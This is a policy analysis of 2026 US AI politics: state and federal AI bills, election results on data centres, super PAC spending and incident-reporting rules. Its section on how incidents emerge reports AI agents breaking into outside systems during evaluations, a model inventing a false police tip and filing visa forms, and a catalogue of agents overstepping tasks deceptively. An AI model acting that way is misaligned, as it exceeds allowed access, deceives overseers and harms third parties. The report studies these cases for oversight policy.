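
| Measure | Strongest requirement | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A pause until a new agency exists | Introduced in September, not passed |
| SB 1047, California | No release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Vetoed in 2024 |
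| RAISE Act, as first passed, New York | The same | Replaced by a weaker version |
| FRONTIER Act, Congress | Outside verification and temporary emergency suspensions | Not passed, with a new version in preparation |
| Colorado's 2024 act | Reasonable care to prevent discrimination | Replaced before it took effect |
| RAISE Act, final version, New York | Safety plans and incident reports within 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 |
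| SB 53, California | Safety plans and incident reports, usually within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
| SB 315, Illinois | Transparency and accountability for the largest models | Passed in May 2026 |
| HB 286, Utah | Safety plans and incident reports | Dropped after White House opposition |
| Colorado's 2026 act | Notices to people affected by automated decisions | Takes effect in January 2027 |
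| White House accord | Outside auditors, by voluntary agreement | Signed in September 2026 |

The measures that survived mostly require companies to disclose information. No measure that would let a regulator or a court stop a release has become law, although the FRONTIER Act still could. Utah's bill doesn't fit this pattern, because it was mild and still failed. There are also too few measures for statistical analysis, especially because New York copied much of its final law from California's.

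### Why laws fall short of opinion

Low salience explains part of the gap. Few voters named AI as the country's main problem before the summer of 2026, so a governor could veto or weaken an AI bill without much fear of losing an election over it. The House's quick vote on electricity bills is consistent with this explanation. But the moratorium failed in 2025, when AI was not a leading issue for voters. Governors and attorneys general did not need a public outcry to defend their own powers, and they had direct access to their states' senators. Organised officials can evidently protect a popular position even when most of the public pays little attention.

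Industry influence is most visible in the details of the laws. Legislators removed audits from SB 53, while companies that had fought SB 1047 were willing to accept a requirement to publish safety plans. In New York, the fines fell by 90% after the bill had passed. These changes favoured the developers, and their lobbying very likely made a difference. But the industry lost the fight over the moratorium and failed to stop Connecticut's law. It was also divided, as Anthropic supported SB 53 while other companies preferred no state law.

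The companies' record looks more consistent given that American institutions make it easier to block a law than to pass one. They needed only one governor's veto to defeat SB 1047, whereas preemption required the approval of both houses of Congress and the president, which they failed to get. Some of their apparent power may therefore belong to anyone defending the status quo. Colorado is an exception, because opponents of regulation there persuaded the legislature to replace a law it had already passed.

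Disagreement over what to do seems to best explain why Congress did not act on the Obernolte–Trahan package in the summer of 2026. Democrats and Republicans had written it together, and some trade groups supported it. Unions, consumer groups and state lawmakers attacked it because it would have suspended, for three years, state rules that they considered more reliable. Their argument was reasonable, since AI can change a lot in three years. Public opinion could not resolve the dispute, because people who want more regulation disagree about whether Washington, the states or the industry should be in charge.

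Disagreement explains much less about what happened in the states. A single legislature doesn't have to choose between state and federal power, and both of California's bills passed with large majorities. The governor and the companies objected to particular duties, and most voters weren't watching closely enough to defend those duties. Low salience and industry influence therefore work together in the states, and researchers could separate their effects only if voters followed a dispute over audits or release bans for months. Such a dispute may arise in Congress in 2027, if Democrats stay united long enough to send Trump a bill.

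## What the 2026 United States elections show

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026, after a campaign full of arguments about AI and the data centres that run it. In NBC News's exit poll, 23% of voters called AI and data centres crucial to their vote for Congress, and another 33% called them a major factor. But when Cygnal, a Republican polling firm, asked after the election what had driven people's votes, AI came last, at 1%.

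### Rating every issue or choosing one

Both figures can be right, because NBC asked voters to rate each issue separately, while Cygnal apparently wanted a single choice. The ratings in the table come from Townhall's *President Trump's 2024 Coalition Just Crumbled. The Exit Poll Numbers Are Stunning* (2026), an article on a conservative website:

| Issue in the NBC exit poll | Crucial or major factor |
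|---|---|
| Government corruption | 90% |
| Cost of living | 89% |
| Iran war | 74% |
| Immigration enforcement | 73% |
| AI and data centres | 56% |

These shares add up to 382%, so the average voter rated nearly four of the five issues as crucial or major. A woman who votes mainly because of prices but also dislikes the data centre planned near her home counts towards AI's 56%, but she adds nothing to AI's score when a pollster lets her choose only one issue. If every voter ranked AI second, AI could score 100% on NBC's measure and zero on Cygnal's.

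*AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) reports that Cygnal's founder, Brent Buchanan, gave the 1% figure at a Newsweek event, but it doesn't give the question's wording. Other pollsters got similar results, though. In an NBC poll in October, only 3% named AI data centres as the most important issue, according to Reason. The exit poll also asked about the country's most important problem, but voters had to pick from six answers that didn't include AI, according to *Doi din trei americani dezaprobă activitatea lui Trump* (2026), a report in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul. That question therefore doesn't measure how many would have chosen AI.

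OpenAI funded an experiment on this problem by the polling firm TrueDot.ai. Lundry (2026) reports in *Data Center Doldrums* that the firm randomly split 1,952 registered voters into two halves. It asked the first half how much candidates' positions on data centres had influenced their vote, and 57% said "a lot" or "some". It asked the second half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and only those who said yes were asked how much. In this half, 33% said that data centres had influenced them. OpenAI had an interest in the result, but the random split makes it likely that the wording caused most of the 24-point gap. NBC's question resembled the first version, so its 56% is probably too high.

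In the same survey, 3% named data centres as the most important issue in their vote, which ranked the issue 14th of 15. A small group like this can still decide a close race. If 3% of voters switched from one candidate to the other, the margin would change by six points. But many of the people who care most about data centres would have voted Democratic anyway. If only a third of the 3% switched, the margin would change by two points. None of these polls measured how many people switched.

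The reports also differ on how many voters expect AI to harm society. A syndicated article on NDTV Profit says two-thirds of voters in the NBC exit poll thought AI would do society more harm than good. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) says only that most voters held this view. In the October poll for ABC News and the Washington Post, 57% of adults called AI bad for society. That poll included nonvoters and used a different question, so the higher exit-poll figure isn't good evidence that opinion of AI worsened in the last weeks of the campaign.

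### The local ballot measures

Voters decided 41 local measures on data centres in ten states, and the side that wanted limits won 40. They approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have helped developers build, according to Mills. Ohio had 21 of the measures.

Other counts differ slightly. Lundry, who built a website to track the results, lists 47 measures on that day and counts 46 wins for the side that wanted restrictions. The elections reference site Ballotpedia also counts 46 out of 47, but for all of 2026, according to Chen's *Election results 2026* (2026). The first of the year's measures was in April in Port Washington, Wisconsin, where 66% voted to require public approval for certain large tax subsidies, according to Route Fifty's *Data centers hit the ballot this year* (2026).

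The most common measure banned data centres that use more than a set amount of electricity, usually 25 megawatts. This limit allows conventional data centres but excludes the huge ones that AI companies want. Several towns in Maine adopted 180-day moratoriums. One measure in Kansas imposed a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026).

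In Wilmington, Ohio, about 80% voted to reverse the council's rezoning of about 546 acres, even though the developer's deal had reportedly already collapsed. Voters also recalled local officials who had supported data centres, including three city commissioners in Piqua, each with at least 70% of the vote, and the mayor of Urbana, with 73%, according to WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026). These recalls were in addition to Ohio's 21 measures.

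Lundry calculated the average vote for restrictions by type of measure:

| Type of measure | Number | Average vote for restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory vote on whether to have data centres | 10 | 81% |
| Vote on a specific project | 6 | 79% |
| Ban on data centres of any size | 4 | 78% |
| Moratorium or pause | 7 | 74% |
| Ban above a size or power limit | 14 | 71% |
| Rule about procedure that doesn't mention data centres | 5 | 51% |

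The remaining measure, in Perry, Ohio, set conditions for tax breaks and passed with 87%. The restrictive side lost only in Harwood, North Dakota, where about three-quarters of 430 voters voted against requiring an independent review and a public hearing for large industrial projects.

Lundry concludes that people vote against a data centre they can picture but are less sure about a procedure. This is plausible, but different towns voted on different types of measure, so differences between the towns may explain some of the gap in results. A Stockton University survey of New Jersey voters is better evidence that distance matters. Respondents split 40% to 40% on data centres nationally, but 52% opposed them in New Jersey and 65% in their own town.

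Only about 260,000 people voted on Lundry's 47 measures, and 73% of them favoured restrictions. These voters weren't a random sample of the country, because more than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives, according to Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026), and so came from places where opponents had already organised. But opposition is also widespread elsewhere. In both the NBC and CBS exit polls, 76% of voters opposed a data centre in their community. NBC ran its poll jointly with other news organisations, so the two figures may come from the same interviews. The separate AP Voter Poll also found about three-quarters opposed.

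The measures will probably stop fewer data centres than the results suggest. WVXU expects projects in Ohio that already have permits or are under construction to go ahead largely as planned. The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) explains that state laws often protect such approvals from later rule changes, and that existing data centres may become more valuable because they will face less competition from new ones.

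### A building next door and advanced AI

Most people who oppose a local data centre give reasons that have little to do with the dangers of advanced AI. When TrueDot asked voters what worried them about data centres, 23% chose higher electricity bills, 15% strain on the grid, 15% harm from AI and 13% water use. Survey researchers writing in Talking Points Memo (2026) asked 1,000 adults in August to explain their opposition in their own words. Environmental damage came up in 28% of the answers, quality of life in 15%, distrust of AI or the industry in 13% and utility costs in 10%.

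The two attitudes are related, however. CBS News found that voters who expected AI to do more harm than good mostly opposed a data centre in their community, while those who thought AI would help society were more open to one. In focus groups, Buchanan heard people call data centres "soulless" and wonder whether companies would use them for surveillance. Some people may mention their electricity bill because it is easier to explain than a general unease about technology.

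UA.News' *63% виборців США проти дата-центрів ШІ поблизу житла* reports that 63% of registered voters in CNBC's October poll opposed an AI data centre within ten miles of their home, while 13% supported one. In a separate question, 52% wanted to pause advanced AI until Congress had adopted safety rules, and 32% wanted to continue to keep up with China. Most MAGA supporters wanted development to continue, but more of them opposed a nearby data centre (40%) than supported one (29%).

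Opinion of data centres has also changed much faster than opinion of AI regulation. Brookings' *why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that a September 2025 poll by the news site Heatmap found the public evenly split on data centres, with 44% in support. In August 2026, 75% of respondents to a Heatmap poll opposed one in their community. The two Heatmap polls may have asked different questions, but Annenberg asked the same questions twice and also found a large rise in opposition to local data centres. The share who wanted more AI regulation barely moved between Annenberg's polls.

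A government could therefore satisfy many opponents of data centres without regulating AI models. It could make companies pay for their own electricity and grid connections, or steer projects away from towns, as Nixon did with the missile sites. Neither step would show whether a new model was safe, and a law on testing models would not help a family living next to a noisy data centre.

Data centre construction and AI safety also divide groups differently. Members of building unions work on many data centres, and union representatives often defend the projects at packed council meetings (Levy, 2026, *Data center controversies have transformed midterms. Here's where different groups stand*). The unions have a direct reason to oppose a construction ban but much less reason to oppose safety tests for AI. Advocates of AI safety might win union support more easily if they kept their cause separate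 from opposition to data centres, though they would lose some of the enthusiasm behind the local campaigns.

Local bans could still slow the development of advanced AI by making computing power scarcer and more expensive. The effect would depend on how many other places accepted data centres, and companies might build more abroad.

### The races in Texas and Ohio

In 2025 Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, said his state would be the "epicenter of AI development". By August 2026 he had ordered regulators to ensure that data centres did not raise Texans' electricity bills, and had promised to end a tax break worth over a billion dollars a year. He also said the state would stop issuing new data centre permits. The campaign group Public Citizen found that it was still issuing some, and the state then shut down its automatic permit system, according to Nazzaro and Frazin in *Voters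 fiercely reject data centers*.

Gina Hinojosa, the Democrat who beat Abbott, had said his pause was "in name only" and promised a moratorium on construction. Ken Paxton, the state's Republican attorney general, had also turned against data centres, and he lost the race for an open Senate seat to the Democrat James Talarico.

Abbott's defeat doesn't show that changing course was a mistake. Brendan Steinhauser, a former Republican campaign manager who now runs an AI safety campaign group, thinks Abbott might have done better if he had acted earlier and more strongly, but that the margin was too large for this to have changed the result. Pennsylvania's Democratic governor, Josh Shapiro, also became more sceptical of data centres before the election, and he won.

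In Ohio, Democrat Sherrod Brown ran advertisements calling his Republican opponent, Senator Jon Husted, "the face of data centers in Ohio". Husted had voted for tax breaks for developers. In August, a memo from the Senate Republicans' campaign committee reportedly called data centres "the anchor hanging around Husted's neck". Brown won by about five points, and a Democrat also won the governorship.

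The memorandum is useful evidence because Husted's own party had no reason to exaggerate his problem in public. It shows that Republican strategists feared the issue, but not how many votes he lost because of it. Husted lost by five points, so a tie would have required about 2.5% of voters to switch from Brown to him.

Politicians may have good reason to change their position on data centres even if very few people choose a candidate over the issue, as long as most of those few want restrictions. The industry may have plenty of money, but few voters outside the building trades will choose a candidate in order to get a data centre. This could help explain why politicians in both parties moved in the same direction.

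### AI and the national swing

Democrats gained almost everywhere, including in places where data centres were not a leading issue. Preliminary results from the SSRS Voter Poll, which Townhall quotes, show that voters under 30 swung towards them by 35 points and voters in rural areas and small towns by 11. CBS News (2026) calls the election a referendum on President Trump. In the NBC exit poll, 63% of voters disapproved of his performance and 44% said opposing him was one reason for their vote. Three-quarters thought the economy was doing badly, and 70% of those voters chose Democrats.

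The researchers who ran the August survey suggest that data centres also helped the Democrats. Among people who opposed local data centres, 48% planned to vote for the Democratic candidate for the House and 25% for the Republican, a lead of 23 points. But Democrats were more likely to oppose data centres in the first place, so they would have had a lead among opponents even if the issue changed no votes. The following table uses the survey's rates of opposition but invents the size of each party group:

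| Group | People per 100 (invented) | Share opposed | Opponents per 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 40 | 76% | 30.4 |
| Independents | 20 | 67% | 13.4 |
| Republicans | 40 | 52% | 20.8 |
| All | 100 | 65% | 64.6 |

If all Democrats and Republicans vote for their own party and independents split evenly, Democrats lead by about 15 points among opponents of data centres, although the electorate as a whole is tied. Party affiliation could therefore explain most of the actual 23-point lead.

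To deal with this problem, the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics. They found that, in both House and Senate races, people who opposed data centres were more likely to support Democrats than similar people who did not oppose data centres, but their article doesn't give the size of the difference.

The controls the researchers name don't include approval of Trump or views of the economy and the war in Iran. An independent who is angry about prices may both oppose a data centre and vote against the president's party. The estimated effect of data centres could then include votes that prices decided. Causation could also run the other way, because people who had already chosen a Democrat may have adopted her view of data centres. Since the researchers asked in August how people planned to vote, the survey can't show what changed in the last two months of the campaign.

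According to the campaign group Climate Power, a post-election poll by Hart Research found that voters in battleground districts preferred Democrats on data centres by 21 points, while neither party had led on the issue in August. *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (NJTODAY.NEWS, 2026) reports these figures without independent verification. CNBC's October poll found a much smaller Democratic lead on the expansion of data centres, 32% to 24%, though it surveyed registered voters nationally. If Climate Power is right that the parties were level in August, it is harder to interpret the August survey as voters rewarding Democrats for their position.

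The evidence from advertising is also inconclusive. Climate Power says campaigns and other groups spent $311 million on advertisements that mentioned AI data centres, including $234 million by Democrats. Reason cites an analysis in which Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't. It suggests that Republicans had also turned against data centres, leaving Democrats less to attack. Campaigns also advertise most in close races, so the Democrats with the most advertising would tend to have the narrowest results whatever the advertisements were about.

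The clearest evidence against a large effect comes from Republican voters. In the CBS exit poll, 62% of Republicans opposed a data centre in their community, but Republicans voted overwhelmingly for their party. The local measures let them oppose data centres and still vote for their preferred candidate, much as the separate vote on the supersonic transport let legislators oppose the aircraft without rejecting the rest of the transport budget.

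A stronger test would compare neighbourhoods near a proposed data centre with similar ones in the same state that had no such proposal. If the first group had swung further to the Democrats since 2024, data centres would be a likely cause. The comparison would still be weak evidence of voters' views on advanced AI, because a dangerous model poses risks to people across the country, not just those near data centres.

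### What the super PACs bought

Two networks of political committees spent heavily on AI policy. Leading the Future, whose backers include the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wants light federal regulation. Public First, which has received money from Anthropic, wants stricter rules. Both used super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates.

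| Network | Reported spending | Congressional candidates backed | Elected | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | At least $54 million | 48 | 41 | 85% |
| Public First | More than $63 million | 17 | 10 | 59% |

These figures come from a syndicated article in NDTV Profit, published when two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided. The spending totals aren't strictly comparable, because Public First supplied its own and Leading the Future's is only a minimum. Federal Election Commission filings would allow a better comparison, since both networks must report their spending on federal races under the same rules. Sources also differ on the total for the losing campaign of the Republican senator Darline Graham in South Carolina. NDTV Profit gives more than $4.1 million, while *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler,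 2026) gives $4.8 million and includes two arms of an allied super PAC.

Leading the Future's higher success rate is weak evidence of its influence, because many of its candidates held safe seats. If 36 of its 48 candidates each had a 98% chance of winning without its help, and the other 12 had a 50% chance, we would expect about 41 to win even if its money had no effect, and 41 did. If Public First had backed five safe candidates and 12 in even contests, we would expect about 11 to win, one more than did. These numbers of safe seats are invented, but they show that two networks could have very different success rates even if neither's money had any effect.

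Choosing hard races creates the opposite bias. Leading the Future's allies rushed to help Graham when a seat that had seemed safe came under threat, so her defeat doesn't prove their money was wasted. She might have lost by more without it. To estimate the effect, researchers would need to compare candidates who had similar chances before the money arrived.

Miller and colleagues report that both networks largely stopped supporting candidates directly in most general elections. Their money may matter more in primaries, where voters can't choose by party label and a safe seat can change hands. Public First spent more than $1.6 million to help Representative Valerie Foushee, a co-chair of the House Democrats' AI commission, who narrowly won her North Carolina primary.

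Money can also buy access to a legislator who was certain to win anyway, and access is especially useful to a group that only wants to block or weaken a bill. However, politicians who receive this support don't always agree with the group's funders. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, but he backed state AI regulations that its funders opposed. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its main beneficiaries, has called for federal guardrails on AI.

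Elon Musk spent far more than the two AI networks combined. Estimates of his total range from $445 million to $474 million, and about $224 million of it supported Republicans in Texas, where they lost nearly all the statewide races. Musk has many political interests besides AI, so counting all his spending as opposition to AI regulation would exaggerate the industry's campaign against it.

### The Bores primary

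Leading the Future's best-known success was the defeat of Alex Bores, the architect of New York's AI law, in a Democratic primary for a Manhattan House seat in June. It spent $8 million against him, while Public First, which wanted more regulation, spent $15 million for him. Those figures make it harder to argue that the industry simply bought the result, though attacks may influence voters more than praise, and primary voters had many other reasons to choose between candidates.

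The race could still discourage other legislators. A state legislator thinking of sponsoring an AI bill may conclude that it could attract millions of dollars in attacks when she next runs for office. She may give less weight to the money spent supporting Bores, because she can't be sure anyone would spend as much supporting her.

But Scott Wiener in California and Manny Rutinel in Colorado, who had also sponsored AI laws, won House seats with Public First's support. Rutinel had made his work on state AI laws central to his campaign. The attack on Bores also hurt Leading the Future. It mobilised advocates of AI safety, and Brockman dropped a plan to give the network another $25 million after OpenAI employees objected.

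Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, expects members of Congress to fear voters more than the industry's money. The local measures make that believable for data centres, since voters removed officials who had supported the centres. Members have seen no comparable punishment over rules on testing or auditing advanced AI, and their judgment there will depend more on whether they expect voters to notice what they do.

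## Whether public attention forces AI programmes into the open

Voters can react to an AI programme or accident only if they hear about it. Secrecy can last even when AI is prominent in politics and many people are looking. Many AI accidents came to light in 2026, but most took months to do so, and often they emerged because a company went back through its own records. There is less evidence that public attention has revealed what governments' own AI systems can do.

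### The argument and the reply

A large AI programme cannot stay hidden for long when the public cares about AI. Stories about AI then attract more readers, so editors put more reporters on the subject. Those reporters can find traces of the programme in building permits, contracts and job advertisements. Employees with doubts know that journalists will listen. Legislators gain by demanding answers, whereas they would gain little if their voters ignored the subject.

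The argument depends heavily on how many people know the secret and less on how many the programme employs, as the Manhattan Project showed. Suppose 1,000 people understand a programme, and each independently has a 0.1% chance of revealing it in a given year. The secret then has about a 37% chance of surviving the year. If public attention doubles each person's chance of talking, that falls to about 14%. For a programme that only 50 people understand, the same change lowers the chance of survival from 95% to 90%.

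The counterargument is that public attention also makes candour riskier. A failure that once got a paragraph in a technical report can now lead to headlines, lawsuits and a hostile bill. Executives may disclose less, or avoid looking for problems they would have to disclose. Governments can also lawfully classify information for national security reasons, which is easier to justify when people describe AI as a race with China.

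Both effects can be put into one formula. Let $D$ be what it costs a developer to admit an incident, $E$ the extra cost if somebody else reveals that the developer hid it, and $q$ the chance of that happening. Hiding the incident costs $q(D+E)$ on average, so a developer that considers only these costs will come forward if

$$q > \frac{D}{D+E}$$

If $D$ and $E$ are equal, the developer discloses an incident when the chance of exposure is above 50%. If attention doubles both costs, the threshold stays at 50%, and more incidents become public only if exposure also becomes more likely. If attention doubles $D$ alone, the threshold rises to 67%, and the developer hides some incidents that it would have disclosed before. Exposure is likely when the victim is another organisation that can report the incident itself, and much less likely when the only evidence is in the developer's own files.

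### How long the incidents of 2026 took to emerge

| Incident | Date | Disclosure | Delay | Who brought it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in by an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 | January | September | About eight months | Anthropic, after widening its review |
| Three break-ins during Anthropic's evaluations | From April | 30 July | Up to about four months | Anthropic, after OpenAI's disclosure |
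| Google's incident | May | September | About four months | A press report, which Google then confirmed |
| Incident involving the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance | 18 June | 10 September, to the government | 84 days | Notice to the Australian government |
| Break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents | 11–13 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | 3 days, then 8 | The victim, then OpenAI |
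| False murder tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | 7 October, to the police | 81 days | Anthropic told the police, who told the public |
| Visa forms sent to the State Department | 19 in August, 1 in May | 8 October, to the department | Two months or more | Anthropic told the department |

Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, announced the break-in four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. OpenAI said that Hugging Face's security team and agents had detected and stopped the activity, CFO Dive reported. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, according to Nairametrics' *AI Kill Switch* (2026), a day after identifying the agents as its own.

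That announcement led to others. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that it prompted Anthropic to check its own test records, where it found that its models had broken into three outside companies undetected. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that Anthropic had scanned about 141,000 test transcripts but missed a separate batch. A wider search found the January case. Anthropic then looked for less serious behaviour and found the false tip and the visa forms.

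In the Philadelphia case, 72 of the 81 days of delay passed before Anthropic knew about the tip. A Claude model invented it during a test on 18 July, Anthropic found it on 28 September and the police heard on 7 October, according to PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026). A spam filter had stopped the tip before detectives saw it. OpenAI's delay also came almost entirely before it knew what its agents had done. The dates in the table don't allow the same calculation for Google or Medicare.

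The delay for 19 of the 20 visa forms was either about two months or about fourteen, depending on which August they date from. PJ Media, an opinion site, says August 2025. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) says only "August", which in an October article would normally mean August 2026. The State Department did not process any of the forms.

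These cases only partly support the argument from attention. Hugging Face made its announcement before AI break-ins had become national news, so it helped create public attention rather than responding to it. The Google case is the clearest example of a journalist forcing a disclosure. Anthropic's reviews fit a version of the argument in which one company's admission leads its rivals to check more carefully, and perhaps makes their own admissions less embarrassing. Legislators' questions don't appear to have led to any of the disclosures in the table.

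The reply also has some support. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police* reports that Anthropic's October account left out the names of the outside organisations, at the request of some of them. Victims may also want to avoid attention. When Anthropic came forward, the White House publicly accused it of "unauthorized and fraudulent use" of government systems. Another company might conclude that it should report faster, or search its old transcripts less thoroughly.

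Like the historical record of secret state projects, the table can't show how often concealment succeeds. It also makes delays look shorter than they are, because an incident from May 2026 that takes fourteen months to emerge won't be public until July 2027.

*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a longer catalogue from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has the same limitation. It lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against the user's intention. In 25 of them, the agent both overstepped its task and behaved deceptively. No agent in the 44 cases took effective steps to disable monitoring or erase evidence from its records. Anthropic could find months-old incidents because its transcripts were intact, and such reviews would be much less reliable if a model could alter its own records.

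### What the law makes developers reveal

Several rules already require developers to report incidents, and others are proposed:

| Rule | Deadline | Who receives the report | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The state's emergency services office | In force |
| RAISE Act, New York | 72 hours | The state | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
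| EU AI Act | Without undue delay | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | In force |
| AI Kill Switch Act, Congress | 15 days | Department of Homeland Security | Not passed |
| Super Intelligence Force statement | Immediately | Affected organisations and the government | Announced without stated penalties |

California's law covers only four kinds of incident. Theft of a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, and loss of control over a model count only if they lead to death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring counts if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. A break-in that affects only computers and data may therefore not qualify.

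The reports are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027 the state will publish an annual summary that doesn't name companies. Large developers must also send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from models that they use only internally, so officials may learn about a system that the public doesn't know exists.

The European rules reveal more about which models exist. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets, or will meet, the threshold for "systemic risk", and the Commission must publish a list of such models. A voluntary code sets deadlines for incident reports of between two and fifteen days, depending on the harm, with five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The Commission issued information requests in August 2026, when its powers to enforce these duties began. Unlike incident reports, such requests don't depend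 on a developer deciding that an incident qualifies.

Deadlines would have made little difference to most of the delays that can be measured, because a deadline starts only when the developer learns of the incident. A 15-day limit would have changed nothing in Philadelphia, where Anthropic took nine days, and a 72-hour limit would have cut the total from 81 days to 75. A duty to keep transcripts and search them regularly would probably achieve more, but companies would have to pay for the searches, and legislators would find the duty harder to explain to voters than a deadline.

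Members of Congress were already interested in incident reports before the summer's break-ins. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a draft by Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran dated 23 June, would have certain developers report to the secretary of commerce. Lori Trahan's planned revision of the FRONTIER Act would expand incident reporting and require disclosures about AI systems that help to build new models with little human involvement, according to Lau and colleagues. They also describe a new cross-party House group that plans to assess the causes of AI incidents, using its members' contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies. Unlike a committee, such a group can't issue subpoenas, so it depends on voluntary help.

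### Insiders and the bills to protect them

Employees can reveal what a reporting law leaves out, if they can bear the risk. SB 53 protects employees responsible for managing critical safety risks and requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal reporting channel. The law gives weaker protection to an engineer or salesperson without those duties.

Two bills in Congress would support whistleblowers. Jay Obernolte's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Ted Lieu cosponsors, would bar employers from retaliating against people who report AI security weaknesses or violations of law. It went to a House committee in May 2025. Obernolte and Lieu's American Leadership in AI Act, introduced in April 2026, combines more than 20 earlier proposals. By late November no committee had held a drafting session on either bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI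 Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Both have bipartisan sponsors, so the delay looks more like low priority than open opposition.

Outside tips have already exposed at least one failure, on the platforms where contractors give feedback on Anthropic's models. A tip alerted the company to it in April. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a separate gap in the protection of those platforms. Anthropic thought it very unlikely that this gap had raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. But it changed its published assessment of its models' risk in February from "very low" to "low", and said that other problems unknown to it were now more likely.

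Anthropic has also let outsiders examine its break-ins. Anthropic says in its September report that METR may read transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents and that employees may share confidential information with METR. The agreement lasts eight weeks unless both sides agree to extend it. This is more access than most of the reporting laws would give an outsider, but Anthropic chose the investigator and the terms. An employee with a legal right to speak would not need the company's permission.

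### Why the AI Kill Switch Act might miss the Hugging Face breach

Lieu and Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The bill would require large developers to be able to shut their models down, and would let the secretary of homeland security order a slowdown or shutdown after a "covered incident". Fines could reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for violating an emergency order.

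The Hugging Face breach evidently gave the sponsors of the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) a good moment to introduce a bill they had already drafted, as Kingdon's theory would predict. The text published by Lieu's office is time-stamped 13 July, three days before Hugging Face spoke publicly about the breach and eight days before OpenAI did. The sponsors cited the breach when they announced the bill, and news reports called the bill a response to it. The earlier drafting may explain why the bill fits the breach so poorly.

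The bill covers an incident only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately provoking or attacking a system to find its flaws. The definition of a "loss-of-control scenario" contains the same exclusion. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation of their hacking ability, so the bill probably doesn't cover the incident, however far its effects spread. Fox News and Tom's Hardware reached the same conclusion.

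The definition of a covered company causes a second problem. The company must offer the AI system to third parties and have earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. One of the two models involved was unreleased, so it could not have met either condition. Read strictly, the revenue test might exclude any model in its first year on the market, since it would have earned nothing the year before. Officials could avoid this by treating successive versions of a product as one technology.

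The bill lets the secretary revise the definitions of a covered company and a covered system by rule, but not the definition of a covered incident. The secretary could therefore solve the revenue problem, but only Congress could remove the exclusion for testing.

A lawyer could argue for a broader reading, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in "a controlled environment" and Hugging Face's systems were plainly outside OpenAI's control. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and OpenAI could reply that its evaluation was still running. A court might accept either argument.

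Some exclusion makes sense because developers test whether models will deceive them or resist shutdown, and they might run fewer tests if they had to report every alarming result as an emergency. The bill could exempt behaviour that stays inside the test and cover anything that reaches someone else's system. That would protect honest testing and still include the Hugging Face case.

Even with that change, the public might learn little from the reports. Under the bill, federal, state and local freedom of information laws would not cover nonpublic information that companies submit. Congress would receive a report on an incident only if the secretary had issued an emergency order. The 15-day deadline is also much longer than the one day OpenAI took to announce its role. But the bill tells officials to consider whether a company volunteered information about a violation when they set a fine,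 which slightly reduces what a company risks by being candid.

Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) quotes a broader objection from Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets. He expects companies to meet the government's minimum standard and stop there instead of competing on safety. He also doubts that an official could use the power quickly enough to stop an intrusion. His doubt about speed is well founded for fast attacks, since Hugging Face's staff had stopped the July break-in before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible, but it is weaker for a model that keeps misbehaving for weeks.

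The government can sometimes shut a model down without the bill. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic couldn't check its customers' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone until 1 July. Export law was poorly suited to this, and it doesn't require anyone to report what a model has done.

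The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. Lieu, who will become chair of the House Democratic caucus in January, wanted it passed before the current Congress ends. He was also drafting a separate bill on testing, auditing and disclosure.

### Secrecy in the government's own AI work

Congress pays for classified programmes partly through secret annexes to its spending and defence bills. Members can read an annex in a secure room, but they can't discuss it with voters or with experts who lack clearance. For the most sensitive military programmes, the secretary of defence may limit reports to the chair and the senior minority member of each defence committee. The director of national intelligence publishes the total intelligence budget each year but not a full breakdown.

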